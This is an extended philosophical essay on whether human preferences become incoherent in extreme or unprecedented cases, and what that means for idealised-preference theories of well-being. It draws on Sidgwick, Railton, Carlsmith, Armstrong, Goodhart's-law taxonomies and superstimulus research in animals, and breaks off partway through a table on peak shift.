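# Incoherence of human values in extreme cases, and idealised-preference accounts of value

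## What idealised-preference accounts claim, and what would count against them

Idealised-preference accounts are philosophical theories about what is good for a person. They hold that something is good for her because she would favour it if her knowledge and reasoning were improved in a specified way, called the idealisation procedure. For example, she might know all the relevant facts or have thought the matter through at great length. Greaves and Lederman (2016) describe the rival theories in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*. Hedonists hold that a life goes well through pleasurable experience. Objective-list theorists hold that things such as understanding, close relationships and freedom are good for a person, and deny that they are good because anyone wants them. Attitude-satisfaction theorists hold that a person's life goes better when she gets what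 she wants. Idealised-preference accounts refine this last view by considering what she would want if suitably improved.

Idealised-preference accounts start from the mix of desires, judgements and commitments that people actually have. This mix may be orderly enough for most everyday choices. It is less clear what happens when someone meets a product engineered to be irresistible, or a moral choice unlike any she has faced before. If her attitudes in such a case contradict one another or shift with her mood, or if she has none that apply, an idealised version of her may have nothing definite to recommend.

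### From wanting to informed wanting

The simplest view, which does not idealise preferences, holds that one state of affairs is better for a person than another just in case she prefers it, all things considered. But a thirsty woman may want to drink from a glass that she believes holds water when it actually holds bleach. She prefers drinking to not drinking, so the view wrongly implies that drinking is better for her. This example comes from an article co-written by crazy88, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives a similar example with poison, and another in which an onlooker wants to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defence attorney.

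In these cases the person has a fact wrong but her deeper aim never changes, as with the woman who wanted water all along. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suspects that part of idealisation's appeal comes from readers who take it to be only this familiar correction of mistakes about means. But defenders of idealisation also want a procedure that can start with a person whose ends are themselves incoherent and produce something she could live by.

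Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who proposed to settle which of two things is better for someone by asking which she prefers when fully acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick gave the first full formula in *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874). He began with Thomas Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires. He objected that a man may drink champagne that he knows will disagree with him, foreseeing the bad effects but not feeling them in advance. Another man may get what he wanted and find it worthless. A prudent person restrains his desire for fine weather, which he cannot bring about, without thinking fine weather any less good. The strength of a desire is therefore a poor measure of the good. Sidgwick proposed instead that a man's good is what he "would now desire and seek on the whole" if he accurately foresaw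 and adequately imagined all the consequences of every course open to him.

The word "now" matters because, as Sidgwick saw, some conduct changes people so that they come to desire a lesser good more than a greater one. A man who lives until death as "a contented pig" will feel no regret, but Sidgwick did not accept this as proof that he had chosen well. His formula uses what the man would desire before the change, given the forecast. Sidgwick also had some reservations about the formula. He found it "somewhat paradoxical" that people should commonly mean anything so elaborate by their good, and thought it closer to common sense to speak of what a person would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason.

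In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published 1971), Rawls argued that a person's good depends on the whole plan of life that would be most rational for him in reasonably favourable circumstances. He would find this plan by reflecting carefully on all the relevant facts and on what carrying out each plan would be like. An object that suits a person's plan counts as good for him only if the plan is itself rational. Rawls also distinguished the quality of a person's reasoning from the quality of his information, which the word "idealised" often runs together. He argued that how rational a choice is depends on how well the person reasons from whatever information he has, however little. Someone can therefore reason flawlessly and still choose the bleach, so an account needs to improve both her information and her reasoning.

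In 1979, Richard Brandt made reflection more like a clinical procedure. According to his test, quoted in Murphy (1999), a desire is rational if it would survive, or arise from, careful "cognitive psychotherapy", by which Brandt meant confronting desires with relevant information. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles, whom Brandt advises to ask whether he would prefer the new post after such therapy. Brandt adds a test of survival that one could imagine somebody running. Its drawback is that it gives no ground for calling a craving irrational if the craving persists through clear and repeated judgements about the facts.

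In 1982 the economist John Harsanyi stated the idea in terms of preferences, defining a person's rational wants as those he would have if he had all the relevant factual information, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in "a state of mind most conducive ...". The last condition, which is new, lets a theorist discount what someone wants while panicking or exhausted. Harsanyi kept the distinction between actual and informed preferences in a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, which has a section on informed preferences about drug addiction.

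### From the informed self to the ideal advisor

All these formulas share a flaw if taken literally. Suppose a woman wants to see a film but does not know when it starts. Looking up the time would be good for her, but her fully informed counterpart already knows it and has no desire to look it up. The article by crazy88 uses this case to show that the two have different needs, so assigning the informed self's wants to the actual person gives bad results.

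Peter Railton's formula repairs this. In an essay of 1986, reprinted in Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, he takes an actual person A and gives him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with full information about his own constitution, circumstances and history and the natural laws that bear on them. The result is A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, were A+ to find himself in A's actual condition. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and cannot tell. Lonnie-Plus can tell, knows that milk would make things worse, and knows how unappealing Lonnie will find the alternative. He would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls the accounts in this tradition Ideal Advisor accounts,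 and the ideal advisor is the improved version of a person whose wishes for her actual self fix what is good for her. (Whether one advisor could weigh all the lives open to a person is a separate dispute.)

Railton gives a psychological answer to why Lonnie should care what Lonnie-Plus wants. If someone became vividly convinced that he would not, on full reflection, want himself to want something, he would presumably feel that this counted against pursuing it. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that this answer covers things people want for their own sake. Zhuang imagines David, who is miserable abroad and wants to turn on the radio, unaware that there is a music festival near his flat. If David already loves music, his present desires explain why he should go to the festival, and Zhuang thinks Railton then loses the independent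 standard he promised. If David would love music only once idealised, it is unclear why that should matter to him now, when he feels nothing for it.

The complaint about present desires looks weak, because Railton deliberately includes a person's existing tastes among the facts that determine his interests. The complaint about acquired tastes is harder to answer. A strong liking for an engineered pleasure might be another taste that a person acquires only by trying it.

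### Making value and detecting it

Carlsmith calls the general form of the view *idealizing subjectivism*. It holds that something is intrinsically valuable relative to an agent if and only if, *and because*, the agent would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after undergoing some idealisation procedure. These attitudes include desires, judgements, commitments and endorsements, where an endorsement is a person's reflective approval of one of her own desires or choices.

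The words "and because" in Carlsmith's definition mean that people's attitudes make a thing valuable. Without them, the definition would also fit the opposite kind of theory, on which value is an independent fact about the world. If full information included the facts about value, fully informed people would favour exactly the valuable things. The "if and only if" would then hold, but they would only be detecting value. Sobel makes the same distinction when he writes that the relevant desires ground the truth about a person's good and do not merely track it.

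David Enoch has turned this commitment into an objection, which Sobel sets out. People charge a watch's battery because the correct time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and nobody would have that reason to charge the battery. Likewise, the objection goes, there is no reason to improve a person's desires before consulting them unless there is already a right answer for them to match. Sobel replies that the improvement is meant only to let the person respond to the option as it really is. A careful tester trying to find someone's favourite ice cream would have her cleanse her palate between flavours and would vary the order of tasting, but need not have any view about which flavour ought to win.

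The reply works well for ice cream, because the taster is already disposed to like or dislike a flavour and the procedure only removes whatever obstructs that reaction. It works less well when a person's goals conflict. She may be torn between two options even when she understands both perfectly, so a more accurate picture of them would not obviously help.

Incoherence threatens idealised-preference accounts in particular because they hold that an improved self's preferences determine what is good, rather than just indicate it. Someone who believes that value is independent of our preferences can treat human confusion as an obstacle to finding out what is good. On Carlsmith's definition, if the improved self reaches no verdict, nothing else could make an answer true.

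Railton's position is slightly different. He holds that the underlying facts about A and his circumstances, rather than the wants of A+, make a claim about A's good true. Those facts also explain why A+ would want what he does. Strictly, then, Railton does not accept the "because" clause as Carlsmith words it. But his view faces the same problem, because if the facts about A's constitution leave open what A+ would want for him, they also leave open what A's good is.

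### Coherence, and three ways to lack it

Preferences are coherent, in the sense that matters here, when they rank options without cycles and do not change with wording, order or passing state. The ban on cycles is the easiest part to make exact. Write X ≻ Y for "she prefers X to Y". One of Carlsmith's examples is a traveller whose preferences run

New York ≻ San Francisco, San Francisco ≻ Los Angeles, Los Angeles ≻ New York.

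No assignment of numbers to the cities can represent this, since New York's number would have to be larger than itself. The cycle can also cost her money. Suppose she holds a ticket to Los Angeles and will pay $10 for any swap she prefers. She pays to exchange it for San Francisco, pays again for New York, and pays a third time for Los Angeles. She now holds the ticket she started with and is $30 poorer, and nothing in her preferences stops her from making the same trades again.

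Greaves and Lederman give a dessert example in which someone prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. They explain why this is a problem for the simple view that being better off just is getting what one prefers. If that view is right, this person is better off with ice cream than with pie, with pie than with cake, and with cake than with ice cream. It is highly plausible that being better off cannot be circular in this way, though they note that a few philosophers disagree.

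Carlsmith supposes that the traveller, once she reflects on what her trades are costing her, would settle on New York, then San Francisco, then Los Angeles. Perhaps she would. But reversing any one of her three preferences breaks the circle, and each repair puts a different city on top:

| Preference she reverses | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles over New York | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles |
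| New York over San Francisco | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York |
| San Francisco over Los Angeles | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco |

A person with inconsistent preferences must give up at least one of them to become coherent, but the requirement of coherence doesn't determine which. Either something else about her determines it, such as how strongly she holds each preference or why she holds it, or nothing determines it.

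The traveller has a *conflict between attitudes*, meaning that she holds several attitudes she cannot all satisfy. Such a conflict need not involve a cycle. Carlsmith also describes a woman who wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes she did not. Another of his characters thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, thinks it acceptable to buy the suit when the money could save a distant child, and sees no morally relevant difference between the cases.

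*Instability* is a different failure. A person may have a clear preference at each moment, but it depends on the order in which she met the options or her state when asked. Sidgwick's champagne drinker has one desire with the glass in front of him and presumably another the next morning. When the result of reflection itself depends on the order of its steps, the failure is path dependence, and longer reflection may only add more points where the outcome could differ.

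Finally, there is *absence*. Sobel considers someone who would love the taste of pineapple but has no desire for it because they have never tried it. This gap is harmless because tasting pineapple would fill it. Other gaps may be harder to fill. For example, we could ask a married woman who should remain her husband's wife if a machine made a perfect duplicate of her, memories included. Her ideas about marriage developed around cases with only one copy of each spouse, so they may not determine an answer. Such a situation is an underdefined case.

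### Where the strain is likely to show

Railton gives a reason to expect people's values to be fairly orderly in ordinary life. In his example, Lonnie, still craving something familiar, happens to drink several bottles of 7-Up, feels better, and over later trips develops a real desire for clear drinks when ill. Trial and error brings his wants closer to his interests without his understanding why. Railton claims no more for this mechanism than for the argument that human eyes should be able to pick out predators and prey. The mechanism is fallible, and he expects people to agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike and where trial and error works well.

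Two kinds of situation seem to count against it. The first involves a *superstimulus*, which triggers a response more strongly than the natural object to which the response was adapted. Males of one Australian jewel beetle species try to mate with discarded brown beer bottles, which are bigger and glossier than any female. Lonnie's learning relied on feeling better as a sign that a drink had done him good, but someone can design a product that produces the feeling without the benefit.

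In a *moral predicament*, moral commitments that are normally compatible require incompatible acts. A man promises a dying friend never to reveal a secret, then learns that the secret would free an innocent prisoner. Keeping his word and helping the innocent had never conflicted for him before, so he has no earlier cases to learn from, and he may never face such a choice again.

### The test

If people choose one way when a question has one wording and the opposite way when it has another, a defender of the simple view has the awkward task of saying which choice counts. This does not refute an idealised-preference account, which counts only the preferences a person would have if informed and rational, because inconsistent choices don't show that those preferences would be inconsistent too. Philosophers moved from actual to idealised preferences partly because they expected people to be muddled,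 and Greaves and Lederman regard the dessert cycle as easy to answer in this way.

The comparison favours the defender a little too much. The column has a correct sum whatever the child writes down, whereas on Carlsmith's definition there is no answer independent of the person's attitudes for her to find. So both sides need to give some reason for their view, the defender that improvement would lead her to a single answer and the critic that it would not.

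Incoherence therefore counts against these accounts only if it would remain after people had better information and reasoned better. One could test this by checking whether an inconsistency shrinks when people learn a fact they lacked, or whether people who see their own contradiction resolve it the same way regardless of which half they saw first. If a formal proof shows that no possible ranking satisfies all of someone's judgements, more facts will not reconcile them, and she has to give one up.

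A theorist can pass the test by stipulating that the idealisation procedure must produce a coherent output, but the traveller's case shows that this achieves little if nothing about her gives a reason to prefer one repair over the other two. The theorist also cannot break the tie by appealing to which city is objectively better for her. Greaves and Lederman rule out conditions of rationality that rest on prior claims about what is good for the person, because the account would then depend on some other theory of the good.

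The article by crazy88 says that a definition of what is good for someone must give a clear and plausible answer in every case. It sets a lower standard for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would wish if they knew more and reflected longer, where those wishes agree, on the ground that a practical method can tolerate some error. The stricter standard is probably too strict even for definitions. As Carlsmith remarks, there really are bald people, although nobody can say exactly who qualifies. Similarly, an account could hold for a person whose preferences are only partially coherent, meaning coherent over some options or situations but not all, and give no answer about the duplicate wife. Giving no answer about whether to take up an engineered pleasure would be a more serious failure, because people want advice on that choice.

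## Why signs of value that agree in ordinary life diverge in extreme cases

To work out what a person would want if she were better informed, an idealisation procedure has to start from evidence of what she wants now, such as the choices she makes and the ones she later regrets. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued that these different kinds of evidence agree mainly because the situations people usually face are so alike.

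### Four signs that usually agree

Armstrong compared four ways of finding out what a person values. An observer can assume that people are roughly rational and infer their values from their choices. For example, an observer would infer from Garry Kasparov's excellent play against the chess computer Deep Blue that he was trying to win, rather than trying to lose and playing well by accident. Observers can also take people's word for what they value, or use emotions such as regret and joy as evidence. Finally, they can specify a procedure of idealised reflection, such as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and use its result.

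Armstrong's explanation for why such different methods give similar answers is that in everyday life, someone who regrets a thing usually also complains about it and avoids doing it again. He imagines a town whose only weather is bright sunny days and snowstorms. Barometric pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature go together so reliably there that a resident could use any one of them in place of the others. Then one day it rains, and the readings no longer match. The resident may want to know which reading to go by, but each instrument still measures what it always did, and they seemed interchangeable only because the town had just two kinds of weather.

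Armstrong expects the same to happen to the four signs of value in unprecedented situations. People cannot simply avoid all such situations, because some, such as a world without absolute poverty, are worth reaching.

Armstrong adds that the signs of value also fail in familiar settings. Some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose in 1919, witnesses in court may not say what they really value, and people pay to be frightened at the cinema. Most of us know when to discount such evidence, but Armstrong sees no explicit rule for when to discount a stated preference, and people don't entirely agree about it. Some economists, for example, deny that mental illness exists, so they would take at face value choices that a psychiatrist would not.

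A defender of an idealised-preference account can accept nearly all of this. She thinks reflection determines what is good for a person, so when it conflicts with the person's regrets or choices, she follows reflection. That seems a fair reply, but an ideal advisor must reflect on something, and must rely partly on the actual person's choices, regrets and statements about what they value. If these conflict most in unfamiliar situations, the advisor has the least to go on in the situations where people most want advice. How serious this problem is depends on the kind of divergence.

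### The arithmetic of diverging tails

The mildest kind of divergence requires nothing odd in anyone's psychology. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, other factors also affect them, so the option that scores highest on one will seldom score highest on the other. Gregory Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, points out that a fast serve helps a tennis player win, yet the players with the fastest serves on record were not the best of their time. Lewis thinks that pursuing one strength often harms others, as when a player neglects the rest of their game to practise serving, but that the pattern is too widespread for this to explain all of it.

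Suppose we score a large number of options on how strongly a person is drawn to them and on how much she approves of them after reflection. Let both scores be standard normal, meaning that they follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let them be jointly normal with correlation r = 0.9. For an option with attraction x,

expected approval = r × x, with a spread (standard deviation) of √(1 − r²).

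An option 4 standard deviations above the mean on attraction therefore has an expected approval of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44. (Lewis gives the multiplier as R-squared, but it is the correlation, r.) About 95% of such options have an approval between 2.7 and 4.5, and only about one in 8,000 falls below 2.

So she approves of the most attractive options very strongly, though slightly less than their attraction would suggest. Her favourite on reflection may still be a different option, because slightly less attractive options are much more numerous. For every 10 options near 4 on attraction, there are about 330 near 3. Those 330 have an expected approval of only 2.7, but about 2% of them, six or seven options, will exceed 3.6, the expected approval of the options near 4.

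This does not undermine an idealised-preference account. An advisor who knows each option's scores for attraction and approval can recommend the one with the higher approval, and even someone who chose by attraction alone would do well.

Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) applies Lewis's point to the meanings of words. Scandinavian countries rank as the happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. Yet everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander suggests that children learn the word "happy" from clear cases like these, in which all the ingredients of happiness go together, so the cases can't teach them how much each ingredient counts. Two people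 could learn from the same examples, agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness, and still disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

More facts about Finland might not settle that disagreement. In the calculation above, an advisor could look up how much the person approves of each option, but in Alexander's example the two people may know the same figures and differ only in how they weigh them. Nothing they learned as children favours one weighting.

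Alexander himself doubts that diverging tails are the right picture for morality. People with great grip strength still have pretty good arm strength. But utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being, might require filling the universe with rats on heroin if taken far enough, and a religious believer would not consider that second best. Alexander prefers to compare moral systems to the lines on a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains. It doesn't matter which line a passenger takes between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. He says that by his own moral intuitions he should follow every line at once, so he feels awful wherever he ends up past West Oakland.

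A reader of Alexander's essay objected that someone with no real moral system underneath his intuitions should be indifferent to both extreme outcomes, so if both disgust him, something definite must be producing the disgust. Another reader replied that a person can have strong immediate reactions and, on careful reflection, set some of them aside, as someone might decide that an animal's cuteness is irrelevant to whether one may kill it. He may then have no settled judgement, even though his reactions are as strong as ever. The reply seems right, but the objection shows that Alexander's attitudes to extreme cases are in conflict rather than absent.

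### When the relation itself changes

On Alexander's map, two things that went together begin to move apart. The bell-curve calculation can't show this because it assumes the same correlation everywhere. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate the two effects in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people select for the measure. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The drop from 4 to 3.6 is an example, and Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this effect. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.

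They describe two ways this can happen. People may have fitted too simple a formula to the cases they observed, or the process that generates the cases may change at some boundary, as the relation between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

An invented example shows how the formula can mislead. Suppose a woman's approval of a form of entertainment depends on the intensity i of the reward it gives, and that

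approval = 12i − i².

Everything she has tried so far has an intensity of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Across those five cases, the straight line fitted to approval is 2 + 8i, and the correlation between intensity and approval is 0.99.

| Intensity | Her approval | Forecast from the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 18 |
| 4 | 32 | 34 |
| 6 | 36 | 50 |
| 10 | 20 | 82 |
| 14 | −28 | 114 |

At an intensity of 14, the forecast is enthusiastic approval, but she disapproves. The i² term subtracts only 1 from 12 at intensity 1, so an observer could easily leave it out, but at intensity 14 it subtracts 196 from 168. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same mistake in machine learning, where people omit the higher-power terms in a formula because these are small in the region they have observed.

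The everyday correlation here is higher than the 0.9 in the harmless case, so a close match between attraction and approval in ordinary life is poor evidence that they will match for a superstimulus. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the regressional effect to interpolation and the extremal effect to extrapolation. It describes the extremal effect as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

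Even without a change of regime, the mild result depends on assuming normal distributions. The measure can be written as the goal plus a discrepancy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether pushing the measure ever higher is useless or harmful depends on how common very large discrepancies are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to cases where the goal and the discrepancy are related. In the case it calls benign, both are normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. The expected goal then keeps rising with the measure, although the correlation between them weakens among the options selected. In the example with r = 0.9, the correlation drops to about 0.4 among options above 4 on attraction.

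They then construct a case in which enormous discrepancies are much more common than under a bell curve and tend to occur when the goal's value is low. A very high score on the measure is then most likely due to a large discrepancy, and the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum. With one choice of parameters, once the required score is high enough, doubling it cuts the expected value of the goal to a quarter. A product designed only to keep people using it could plausibly resemble this case, since its designers may find it easier to raise use than approval. That is a guess about human preferences and doesn't follow from the theorem.

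Idealisation would remove this sort of failure in the invented example. The woman has a definite attitude at every intensity, and an advisor who knew her whole curve would tell her to stop at about 6. Whoever extrapolated from her everyday choices made the mistake, and better information corrects it.

### Situations without a verdict

Every row of the table has a number in its middle column, but an underdefined case, such as that of the duplicate wife, would have none. In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a similar gap in the meanings of words. As Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a word has *open texture* if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagines watching what is plainly a cat grow to a gigantic size, and asks whether we should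 call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Nothing speakers have said or done so far settles the question.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we could make it precise by agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. With open texture, we don't know in advance where the gaps in a word's definition are. Shapiro and Roberts quote Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother", which nobody finds vague in ordinary use. Speakers could assume that the woman who produced the ovum also carried the foetus and, adoption aside, reared the child. Once technology separates these roles, Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which woman is the real mother.

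Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, complains that Waismann does not properly distinguish points about meaning from points about knowledge. That distinction is essential for idealised-preference accounts, because full information would help an ideal advisor only with gaps in knowledge. If we merely don't know whether the giant creature is a cat, a biologist might find out. But if the meaning of "cat" leaves the case open, the biologist could know everything about the animal and still have to decide what to call it.

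Armstrong applied a similar idea to values and called such situations "morally underdefined". He imagines that people can copy their brains into computers, but imperfectly. This would end death and perhaps most suffering, but a copy might have a subtly altered personality, or lose its memories over a year and keep them only as stored images and videos. The question is how much of this someone should accept to avoid dying. Another of his examples is a race of willing slaves. Our objections to slavery developed around people who did not want to be slaves, so it is unclear which of those objections still apply. Armstrong stresses that a wrong answer could be a disaster, because some of these situations involve both a huge possible good and a huge possible harm.

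One commenter objected that every possible state of the universe is perfectly definite. Armstrong agreed, but said that our moral intuitions are underdefined. This makes the problem worse for an idealised-preference account, because even a complete description of the copied brain would add nothing to the attitudes we use to judge it.

In another of his examples, a dying parent gives their child an old map and a compass and tells them to go west. The parent associates the west with adventure and riches, and neither of them knows that the world is round. The instruction is clear at first, but near the edge of the map the child has to choose between following the compass, looking for adventure, and going wherever the parent would have wanted, three goals that the parent never had to distinguish.

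Richard Ngo generalises from such examples in *Arguments for moral indefinability*. He holds that no ethical theory gives acceptable answers to all moral dilemmas while also being as simple, precise and non-arbitrary as we would like. An acceptable theory may sometimes endorse neither a claim nor its denial, even when the choice matters. It may instead endorse an imprecise claim but reject every precise version of it, or apply one set of principles when fewer than some number of lives are at stake and another set above that number, with no good reason for the cut-off.

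Ngo's main argument is evolutionary. Moral intuitions helped our ancestors to coordinate by giving them ready responses to particular kinds of event. Many selection pressures shaped these responses, some of them contradictory, so we shouldn't expect principles drawn from them to stay consistent at far larger numbers or in far starker trade-offs. His example is that killing children seems terrible and not having children seems fine, but human extinction seems terrible whether it comes from killing or from not having children. He also appeals to the open texture of concepts. We have no exact criterion for being alive that settles whether viruses or embryos qualify, and he finds it implausible that we will ever have one for contentment or boredom.

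The thesis does only limited damage to idealised-preference accounts, because they require an informed person to have preferences but don't require a theory that predicts them. Ngo compares the thesis to the claim that no principled theory specifies exactly which foods he enjoys. That may well be true, yet he either enjoys a given dish or he doesn't. Likewise, an informed person could have a definite preference in every case even if no simple theory would predict those preferences.

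Ngo's direct objection to idealised reflection is more serious. He argues that there is no canonical idealised version of a person, and that different ways of idealising her could lead to very different ethical beliefs. He adds that appealing to an idealised self "simply passes the buck", since she might study his arguments and accept them. A defender could answer that the account is meant to leave such questions to the idealised self. But if she concludes that some question has no answer, the account has to accept her conclusion. One commenter on Ngo's essay broadly shared his diagnosis but found indefinability harder to accept, and would rather give up the assumption that there is one ethics for everybody.

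### Whether wiser people could repair the failures

Armstrong had written that in extreme situations the four methods would no longer correlate with one another, let alone with any fundamental measure of human values. Wei Dai, another contributor to LessWrong, did not see why this should hold for idealised reflection, specifically *indirect normativity*, Paul Christiano's proposal to consult simulated people who work in an ideal environment and try their best to determine what human values are. Dai asked why their answer wouldn't correlate with actual human values, and how anybody could hope to do better if it didn't.

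Armstrong replied that the members of such a group might give in to social pressure, or that the strange environment might twist them in ways we can't yet predict. Since we can already describe such failures from outside, he argued, the group's verdict can't define human values. Another participant pointed out that the idealised people could take the outside view too. They could quarantine part of the process, inspect it, and remove any fault that we can foresee.

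Armstrong called this an "almost fully general counterargument", since it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of the problems himself and did not trust the idealised people to notice them, or to notice them before altering themselves. Including many more people would help with that but would also increase the danger from social dynamics. He thought people today have an advantage because they understand the pressures they are under and agree more with their own values than with those of a future simulated self.

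Armstrong's argument works well against a carelessly specified procedure but less well against the whole approach. When he worries that someone might become twisted, he is applying a standard, presumably one he holds now, and a defender can write that standard into the procedure. She could, for instance, discount any change in the advisor that the original person would not endorse. This deals with the failures we can name, but Dai is right that careful people would probably find others.

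Careful people can find a mistake if there is one. But in an underdefined case, such as a question about a race of willing slaves, they might find no mistake in either answer and have to choose, and a second group just as careful might choose differently. Dai's reply gives no reason to think the groups would agree, and Armstrong's gives no reason to think they wouldn't. Armstrong concluded that we first need a better theory of what human values are, including a way to combine a person's partial preferences.

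### Concepts that people have extended

The argument so far may seem to count against extending any old concept to new cases, which people do all the time, often for good reasons. Before Einstein, people assumed that two events either happened at the same time or didn't. Relativity showed that the answer depends on the frame of reference, and as Shapiro and Roberts note, physicists changed their use of "simultaneous" because the physics required it. Many philosophers would say that science can also guide our use of "gold". They think the word refers to whatever nature the familiar samples share, so future science can settle whether it applies in cases no speaker has considered.

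When science gives no such help, Shapiro and Roberts say, speakers can still decide the new case by agreement, let the word take on several meanings, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". These remedies work for words because people mostly need them to be clear in situations that arise, but they work less well for values. Knowing that one woman is a child's biological mother and another the gestational mother does not tell a court which of them should raise the child. And if people settle by agreement whether becoming an imperfect copy is good for someone, it is hard to see how they have discovered what she would want.

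Armstrong has since become more hopeful about extending concepts. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says that some concepts have a single successor. The energy of modern physics, for example, clearly succeeds Newtonian energy. But "temperature" has at least two successors, one in physics and one in the study of how warmth feels. His favourite moral example is the declaration that all men are created equal. Its authors did not intend votes for women, yet he sees a relatively straight line from their words to the suffragettes.

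That line is easier to see now than it would have been in 1776, and another of Armstrong's examples has no single line. The United States constitution contained no rule on whether a president could stop states from seceding. James Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government had no power to prevent it, while his successor, Abraham Lincoln, claimed war powers to do so. Both men were extending the same precedents, and each could give reasons. So good reasons for an extension don't show that equally careful people couldn't reach a different one.

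In the interview, Armstrong says that no theory guarantees that human values will extend to very unfamiliar situations, or that they won't, and that the question is far more experimental than theoretical. That seems right for idealised-preference accounts as well. The arithmetic and the examples give good reason to expect the signs of value to diverge at some point. But we can't learn from them how often people reach that point, or whether someone who has reached it would recover a settled preference by thinking longer. Answering those questions requires studying people whose cravings have in fact diverged from what they enjoy or approve of.

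## Laboratory and clinical evidence on engineered rewards

Biologists first studied engineered rewards in birds and fish by comparing an animal's response to an artificial object with its response to the natural one. Researchers later learned to measure effort and pleasure separately in rats. Human patients could also say whether they approved of what they were doing.

### Eggs, beaks and a painted rod

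The Dutch biologist Tinbergen (1948) wrote in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* that an animal's innate responses depend on a few features of its surroundings, which he called sign stimuli. Male three-spined sticklebacks, for instance, attack rivals with red bellies, and they attacked crude models with red undersides much more intensely than lifelike models without any red. A robin defending its territory will attack a bare tuft of red feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

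These dummies beat realistic models that lacked the cue. A superstimulus has to beat the natural object. Tinbergen and a colleague, Perdeck, described one in 1950. Newly hatched herring gulls peck at a parent's bill to make it regurgitate food. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) recounts that the chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, which looks very little like a gull. Several bird species also respond more strongly to eggs of exaggerated size or colour. Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends took about 200 fake eggs to a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* reports that colour and dots made little difference and square eggs were unpopular, but gulls would go to great lengths to retrieve a big egg with rounded corners.

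Writers often cite Tinbergen's famous gull experiment as showing that chicks prefer a red patch on the beak, but in his original data they pecked more at a black one. He later decided that his method was flawed, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures. Carel ten Cate traced the changes in an essay whose abstract the blogger Machteld (2013) reposted. He found that later publications differed more and more from the original study, even about when and how Tinbergen had done it.

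ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, then ran the experiment both ways, using replicas of the models. Red was not the favourite when they presented it more often than the other colours. When they presented every model equally often, red came first, as Tinbergen had expected. The chicks had lost interest in the model they saw most.

So Tinbergen's corrected figures were about right, although he never carried out the experiment he described. The replication also bears on how to interpret unstable choices. The chicks' ranking changed with the schedule of presentation, but a fairer procedure revealed a reasonably definite underlying preference, as is supposed to happen with Sobel's ice-cream taster.

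### Why a response overshoots

Natural selection can only adjust responses to objects that animals meet. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* gives an example from a fish that lives in the shells of dead snails. The researchers printed replica shells with features up to three standard deviations above the population mean. The most common pattern of preference was open-ended, meaning that the fish favoured the most exaggerated shells on offer. A preference for slightly exaggerated shells may do more good than harm, and if very exaggerated ones are rare, the lack of an upper limit hardly matters until somebody manufactures them.

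Learning can produce the same overshoot within one animal's life. Psychologists call it *peak shift*. An animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and a similar one does not, and afterwards responds most strongly to a third stimulus that it has never seen, further away from the unrewarded one. Suppose a bird gets food for pecking at a disc of size 5 and nothing for a disc of size 4. Suppose too that each lesson spreads to discs of similar size, and that the bird's response is the difference between the two tendencies. With invented numbers:

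| Disc size | Tendency to approach | Tendency to avoid | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
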